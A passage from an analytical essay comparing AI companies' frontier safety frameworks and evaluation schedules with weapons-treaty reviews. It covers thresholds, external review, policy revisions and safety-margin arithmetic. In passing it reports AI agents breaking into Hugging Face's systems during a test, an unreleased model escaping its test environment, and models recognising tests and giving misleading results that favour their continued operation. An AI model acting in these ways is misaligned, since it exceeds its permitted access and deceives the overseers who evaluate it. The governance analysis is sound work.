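The other limitation was the age of the models. They dated from mid-2025, so they were more than six months old when the results came out in February 2026, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Anthropic complained of this problem that same month. It had supported a large laboratory trial that gave ambiguous results, and it observed that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The trial by Hong and colleagues is therefore good evidence of what models could do for novices in the summer of 2025, but weak evidence of what they can do now.

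Nobody can run an equivalent trial for the higher, novel-weapons threshold, because it would mean asking well-funded scientists to develop a new weapon of mass destruction. Developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as harmless stand-in tasks and expert opinion. Anthropic had already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged from such indirect evidence that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

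This doubt applies more to the next model than to the present one. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin so that tests would give warning before a model reached a threshold. The company dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large it should be. An assessor may now correctly judge that a model lacks a dangerous skill but have little idea whether its successor will have it.

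### When the evidence is inconclusive

In 2012 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board wrote that it had too little information to assess the Novichok nerve agents, and it recommended no preparations for them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, despite similar uncertainty. It had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic training build a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out.

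Part of the evidence came from a trial in which volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The difference was large, but good written plans may fail in the laboratory, as the novice trial later suggested. Anthropic's safeguards included filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security around the model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it without the filters.

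The Board and Anthropic reached different decisions because the Board wanted good evidence of danger before recommending action, whereas Anthropic wanted good evidence of safety before going without safeguards. Under the break-even rule for acting without proof, Anthropic's default is better whenever the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm they might prevent. Anthropic reported that the burden of applying them would be reasonable.

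Anthropic's decision was also easier. A company can change its own product within weeks and reverse the change later, while the Board could only advise governments. Anthropic had written down in advance what it would do if a model came close to the threshold. Nobody had told the Board what should happen after a finding of "insufficient information", so no action followed.

Precaution becomes harder as the safeguards become more burdensome. If OpenAI could not rule out a Critical biological capability, following the same default would mean halting development, which would give everyone in the company a reason to hope that the evidence rules the capability out. OpenAI has already faced this uncertainty in cybersecurity, where it reported in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical capability.

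If models keep improving and the tests remain inconclusive, developers will eventually be unable to rule out anything, and a threshold that every new model might have crossed no longer helps them tell one model from another. Anthropic ran into this problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but found that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whatever it decided about the threshold. Doing the safety work without first deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold avoids much of the argument, provided the work doesn't take too many resources.

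A precautionary decision may also fail to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince other companies and governments to act, but found that its uncertainty made the case weak. The Board had similar worries about its credibility, but a developer can protect its own model before trying to convince others.

OpenAI's framework could miss future dangers because it fully tracks only those that meet five criteria, one of which is that evaluations can measure them. Dangers that don't meet all five go into a second group for further research, with lighter obligations. This is more than the Board did about Novichoks, because OpenAI at least assigns someone to keep looking. But the Novichok case showed that a danger can be hard to measure and still be large.

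### Who decides whether a model has crossed

Developers judge their own models. At Anthropic, staff experts write a risk report and colleagues criticise it, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees those leaders.

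A developer that assesses its own model has a conflict of interest, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980 review of genetic engineering. The developer has less to hide, but it stands to lose a great deal of money if it finds that the model is too dangerous to release. It also knows far more about the model than anyone else, so the practical remedy is to keep its scientists involved and let outsiders check their work.

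Anthropic's policy requires an external review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the published risk report leaves out so much that a reader could not properly judge its conclusions. Crossing the novel-weapons threshold does not by itself require a review. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to request a review on any subject, and the company may commission others voluntarily.

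The trustees must approve reviewers, who may not have a financial stake in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can publicly criticise a decision but cannot overturn it.

Published criticism has already exposed weak reasoning. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Nobody published such criticism of the papers that governments submitted to the 1996 biological conference.

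METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers have to trust METR, much as outside chemists had to trust the Board's 2023 report without its references.

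Both of these reviews were about AI research. Outside checks on weapons capabilities began earlier. British and American government institutes tested the biological abilities of an Anthropic model before its release in 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as another evaluator. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside groups to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Those subjects do not include the ability to help build a weapon, although good safeguards would limit the damage from it.

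Some critics think arrangements like these are nearly worthless. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

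The point about authority is correct, and Anthropic's chief executive seems to accept part of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws on risk assessment, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law would stop a company from dismissing an evaluator whose findings it disliked, but it would not supply more qualified people. Legal powers are also useful only if someone is prepared to use them, and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection. METR still provides some check without legal authority, because it publicly said that an Anthropic safety argument was inadequate.

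### Five versions in 134 days

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention changed its schedules once in 23 years, whereas Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Trustees can request external reviews and must approve reviewers |
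| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff guaranteed a complete risk report |

Treaty members were far too slow to update a list, but they never had to change the general purpose criterion. Anthropic keeps its tests up to date, but it has also repeatedly rewritten the general descriptions that the tests are supposed to serve.

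Some of the revisions were useful. Version 3.0 was ambiguous about whether "doubling the rate of progress" meant faster improvement in AI or more productive researchers, and version 3.1 clarified this. Version 3.2 gave the trustees more power over the company. Anthropic also publishes each new version with the changes marked and its reasons for them, so critics can see exactly what changed, which is rarely so easy when a government wants to narrow its treaty obligations.

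Version 3.0 was a much larger change. Its predecessor, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to do the latter alone.

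Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. It also said that a single company might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards, citing a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by setting weak requirements for the future safeguards, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

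These are serious arguments, and admitting that a promise is unrealistic is better than quietly breaking it. But a company under commercial pressure would be likely to make them whether or not they were true. The Soviet scientist who campaigned for a biological weapons programme could claim that the Americans probably had one too, and he was wrong. A developer that appeals to its rivals' behaviour therefore needs good evidence of what they are doing. If Anthropic relies heavily on this argument, Version 3.4 requires it to publish an analysis of its competitors, and both the board and the trustees must approve the decision.

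OpenAI has made a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reports that the company once ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Under the 2025 revision, it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

In May 2025, the month it first switched on its stronger safeguards, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard they had to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting round the filters, which would not involve stealing the model, and that few employees could steal it. That may be right, but the timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the company corrected a mistake in the standard or lowered it because the deadline had arrived.

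The chemical treaty deals with this by making changes to its schedules take effect only after 180 days. Such a delay would be dangerous when a developer wanted to tighten a threshold, but would do little harm if it applied only to loosening one. The developer could then correct a threshold that was too strict, but not in time to help a model it was about to release.

A company can still act cautiously after loosening its policy. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Since version 3.1, Anthropic's policy had made clear that the company could pause even when no rule required it. But the company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, which fixed thresholds were mainly supposed to prevent.

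## Deciding when to evaluate AI models

A threshold offers no protection until someone tests the model against it, and an ability that appears after one test goes unnoticed until the next. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, early company policies typically called for tests during training, before release and after release. Developers have timed these tests by date, by growth in the computing power used to train a model, and by events such as a release or a surprising result.

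### A report every three to six months

Anthropic relies heavily on a regular schedule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering every model it has released and some that it uses only internally. The schedule applies to the reports, and staff can run tests at any time. A fixed deadline lets outsiders easily see when the company is late. It also makes staff re-examine older models, which is useful because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

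Each report describes Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. If reports came out six months apart, a model released just after one report's cut-off date could wait seven months to appear in the next. Anthropic fills part of this gap by publishing analyses of individual models. It publishes one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from automated AI research or from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

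The 30-day rule does not cover chemical and biological weapons, so a dangerous ability in either area requires a separate analysis only when Anthropic releases the model. Waiting until release is reasonable for the risk of public misuse, because the public has no access before then. But a thief or a dishonest employee could get access earlier, and outsiders who might need to prepare would have less warning.

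Shorter intervals also have a drawback. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the planned interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval forced staff to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. Some delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention had a similar worry about asking a new science body for too many reports.

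### Growth in training compute

The early frameworks also tied evaluations to effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's framework called for them after a fourfold increase.

Under a compute trigger, evaluations become more frequent when development speeds up. In an example from Anthropic, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At that rate, a developer would reach a fourfold increase every 7.6 months and a doubling every 3.8 months. If growth rose to 81-fold a year, both intervals would halve without a change to the policy. Under a calendar rule, the time between evaluations would stay the same, and twice as much progress would occur between them.

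However, a developer can make a model more capable without much more training compute, for instance by giving it new tools or teaching it to work through a problem in stages. Anthropic therefore also required an assessment after six months of such accumulated improvements, even if compute had not grown fourfold.

A model's abilities do not grow steadily with compute. Language models acquired much of their ability to learn from examples in a prompt during a short stretch of training. If a dangerous skill developed the same way, a developer that tested only after each fourfold increase in compute might not discover it until well after it had appeared.

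The current version of Anthropic's policy has no compute trigger, but OpenAI has revived a related idea. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when the model has reached a safety checkpoint. Unlike compute, which measures what went into training a model, perplexity measures something the model has learned. But a model that predicts text slightly better isn't necessarily more useful to someone building a weapon.

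### Releases, training runs and surprises

Event triggers place the test close to when the danger might change. Release is the obvious trigger because it gives many more people access to the model. But by then the developer has finished most of the training, may have used the model internally for months, and has a commercial reason to keep to the launch date.

OpenAI now favours an earlier trigger. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that safety cases would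 be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

Triggering an evaluation earlier gives more warning but leaves less to test. Before training begins, there is no model, so the developer has to forecast what it will be able to do. Halfway through training, staff can test an unfinished version, but it may lack skills it will gain later.

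Rules that require an evaluation after a certain event also depend on someone recognising that event. Under Anthropic's policy, staff must decide whether a new model is "significantly" more capable than earlier ones. A series of small updates might never seem to meet that description, even if their combined effect was large. A calendar deadline is a useful backstop because it applies whether or not anyone has noticed a change.

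### Rules in Europe and California

Some rules about when to evaluate models now come from outside the companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet those in California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act.

OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its risk reports on the most capable of its models that are subject to the EU rules. It can leave a report unchanged if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. It will update a report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Further training, a riskier use of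 the model or a serious incident could provide such grounds.

OpenAI may also run lighter tests between full assessments, such as when it updates a model. Under both the Code and SB 53, it reviews the framework itself at least every 12 months. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model by the time they release it.

The six-month rule only sets a deadline for a decision, which may be to do nothing. A developer could honestly but wrongly believe that an unchanged model has the same abilities as before, when users have since learned to get more out of it. OpenAI partly guards against this mistake by treating a single round of tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

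### Reviews of the whole field

Company tests cover one developer's models at a time, while international panels try to assess AI as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between.

Bengio also co-chairs a 40-member scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) came out in July. The panel plans to update the report through the year and publish short briefs on new developments as they arise, so it reports both on a schedule and in response to events. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board also works between its five-yearly reports, but the UN panel has committed from the start to revising its main assessment.

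The panel's mandate is to provide evidence without prescribing policy, so others choose the thresholds. Its members warned that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but that it may arrive too late to act on. Faster reports reduce this problem but don't remove it. An ability that doubled every four months would grow eightfold between annual reports.

### What OpenAI found in August 2026

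In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests showed that Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing, had much stronger cybersecurity skills than the company had seen before. OpenAI decided it could no longer rule out capabilities at the Critical level, the higher of its two thresholds. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

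| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Concludes that Astra meets the Critical threshold and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | Launches the model as GPT-6 Astra |

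*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites both the Astra finding and an earlier security incident as reasons for the slowdown. A few weeks earlier, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra* (2026), places the two-week pause after this incident. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also links the pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment. An accident therefore seems to have stopped some of the training, much as the Salisbury attack prompted the change to the chemical schedules.

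Still, testing during development gave OpenAI useful time. If it had tested only every three months, it might have learned of Astra's abilities almost three months later. Requiring a test only before release would have protected the public, but staff could have kept training and using the model in the meantime without the stricter security.

Tests established within a few days that Astra might have a Critical capability, and OpenAI took another 25 days to announce that it did. Waiting for that confirmation before taking precautions would have lost most of the advantage of testing early. During the longer assessment, Astra scored 100% on a public test. Staff were concerned that it might have seen the answers in training, so they built another test from 20 security flaws that had become public more recently. Because models may have seen existing tests, developers that want to test frequently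 need a steady supply of new questions.

OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after its announcement, whereas governments took 27 months to amend the chemical schedules. The comparison favors OpenAI because it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release since February and, unlike a government seeking to amend the schedules, did not have to persuade 192 others. OpenAI also assessed the danger and the safeguards itself, and made the decision to release. An outsider could reasonably question whether 27 days was long enough, but Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the released model was harder to trick into giving forbidden help than its predecessor.

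OpenAI halted the roll-out of a later model over safety concerns, and the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected scientists' responses. The halted launch exposes a weakness in the EU exception for models about to be surpassed. A developer that did not update its report because it expected to release a better model within a month could be left with an outdated one if it then cancelled the launch.

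### How much abilities grow between checks

According to the delay formula used earlier for treaty reviews, a new ability exists for an average of half the interval between checks before anyone looks for it. The effect of this delay depends on how quickly the ability grows. An ability that doubles every three months grows 2-fold during the average delay with six-monthly checks and 4-fold with annual ones. With checks every five years, the average delay is 30 months, enough for ten doublings, or growth of about 1,000-fold.

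A doubling time of three months is a pessimistic assumption. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete, measured by how long they would take a person, had been doubling every four to seven months. The table gives the growth during an average wait for doubling times of three, four and seven months.

| Checks | Average wait | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
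|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 3 months | 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Every year | 6 months | 4-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Every five years | 30 months | 1,000-fold | 180-fold | 20-fold |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a five-year interval would be far too long. The choice between six-monthly and annual checks is less clear-cut. A developer that expects a seven-month doubling time might prefer one thorough annual assessment to two hurried ones, but the case for more frequent checks is much stronger if the doubling time is three months.

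These figures come from software, and dangerous abilities in biology may grow faster or slower. Researchers can also measure software tasks by how long people take to complete them, but nobody has an equally good unit for how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A test score is a poor substitute, since a rise from 45% to 90% does not mean the danger has doubled.

Detecting a dangerous ability is only part of the delay before safeguards are in place. Suppose developers check for the ability every six months, take one month to report a result and take six months to build safeguards. The ability would go undetected for three months on average, so the average total delay would be 3 + 1 + 6 = 10 months. Quarterly checks would reduce it to 8.5 months. Preparing most of the safeguards in advance, so that they took only one month to finish, would reduce it to five months even with checks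 every six months.

### Setting a warning level

A developer can allow for the delay by acting before a model becomes dangerous. It sets a warning level below the danger level, with enough distance between them to finish the safeguards in time. The distance should be based on the longest possible wait, because a model might cross the warning level the day after a check:

safety margin = 2^(total delay ÷ doubling time)

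The total delay is the full interval between checks plus the time for reporting and building safeguards. If checks happen every three months, reporting takes one month and building safeguards takes six, the total delay is 10 months. An ability that doubles every three months will grow about 10-fold in that time, so the warning level should be about a tenth of the danger level.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete a task that takes an expert 40 hours. The developer should start building safeguards when a model can complete a similar task that takes an expert four hours. With the longer doubling times that the UN panel cites, the developer can wait until a model can complete longer tasks than that.

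| Checks | Total delay | Margin if ability doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 10 months | 10-fold | 5.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Every six months | 13 months | 20-fold | 9.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Every year | 19 months | 81-fold | 27-fold | 6.6-fold |

For software tasks, the cited measurements therefore support a margin of about 3-fold to 6-fold with quarterly checks. A 10-fold margin is better understood as insurance against faster progress, and it may be worth having because a wrong guess could do serious harm. If a developer chose the 2.7-fold margin and the ability then doubled every three months, the developer would have a little over four months between the warning level and the danger level, but might need ten.

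Too large a margin also causes problems. With a 10-fold margin and a seven-month doubling time, a model would cross the warning level about 23 months before it became dangerous, although the developer needed only ten months' notice. The developer would restrict legitimate users for about a year longer than necessary. Staff who saw no sign of danger in that time might come to see the warning as a false alarm.

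Anthropic dropped its original 6-fold buffer because the right size was hard to choose. That difficulty is a good reason not to treat any single number as precise. A developer could instead publish its assumed doubling time and recalculate the buffer after each new model, so that outsiders could check the assumption against results.

### Sudden jumps

The margin works only if ability grows fairly smoothly, but it often jumps when a developer finishes training a new model. Suppose the latest model manages tasks of just under four hours. It is still below the warning level, so the developer has no reason to act. The next model then manages tasks four times as long, or almost 16 hours. Even if growth returns to a doubling every three months, a model will reach the 40-hour danger level about four months later. Reporting and building safeguards take seven months, so the safeguards will be about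 three months late.

If the next model improved by much more than 10-fold, it would pass the warning and danger levels at the same time. The developer would not learn that it should prepare safeguards until it already needed them.

A model's success rate on a task can jump even when the underlying skills improve gradually. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time. Raising its reliability on each step to 95% raises its success rate on the task to about 60%. Testing the steps separately would show a modest improvement, even though the model had become more than five times as likely to complete the whole task.

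Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its misalignment analysis that capabilities might "change suddenly with scale." Any estimate that assumes past growth will continue has the same limitation.

Testing during training can help by dividing a large jump into smaller ones. If a training run raised an ability 16-fold through steady growth, a developer that tested it after each doubling would have three chances to stop before the end. This fails if the ability appears suddenly between two tests. The safest response is to have safeguards ready for a stronger model than anyone expects, which means building some that may never be needed.

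### Differences from treaty reviews

AI developers can test their models directly, which is probably their greatest advantage over treaty reviewers and makes frequent evaluation much more worthwhile. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board could not test the Novichok nerve agents in 2012 because it had no samples and no reliable data, whereas OpenAI could give Astra a set of tasks and have results within days. Frequent testing gives a developer new evidence each time the model changes, but a review committee that meets more often may only reread the same published papers.

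This advantage may shrink, as the United Nations panel found that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising test conditions and producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. If so, running the same evaluation more often would not help much, because each run could fail for the same reason, as with treaty reviews of secret weapons programmes.

Models also change much faster than the treaties' review intervals allow for. At the growth rates the panel cites for software tasks, an ability would increase between 380-fold and 33,000-fold over five years. Developers therefore cannot use the treaties' five-year interval to decide how often to test, although the formula for the delay still applies.

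Companies can respond faster than governments, but each worries about falling behind while it waits. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

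The doubling times give a rough idea of how much a rival could gain during a six-week delay. If the rival kept to the trend for software tasks, its models would be able to complete tasks 15% to 27% longer than before. A company might well accept one such delay, but several could eliminate its lead.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on news of the pause. The rise is weak evidence about the cost of pausing, since share prices move for many reasons and investors may have expected the pause to be short.

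Competition gives developers that can decide when to test a reason to put off tests that might delay a profitable release. A published date or a rule about training runs makes postponing a test harder, because staff and outsiders can see that it is due. The developer can still change the rule, though, and companies have often rewritten their frameworks.

Rivals would have less reason to fear delay if they all had to stop at the same points. OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. As with an arms control treaty, the limits would reassure each participant only if it could tell whether the others were complying. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the company wants the first check to cover how well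 people can monitor a model, but has not said exactly where the limit should be or how a developer would pass.
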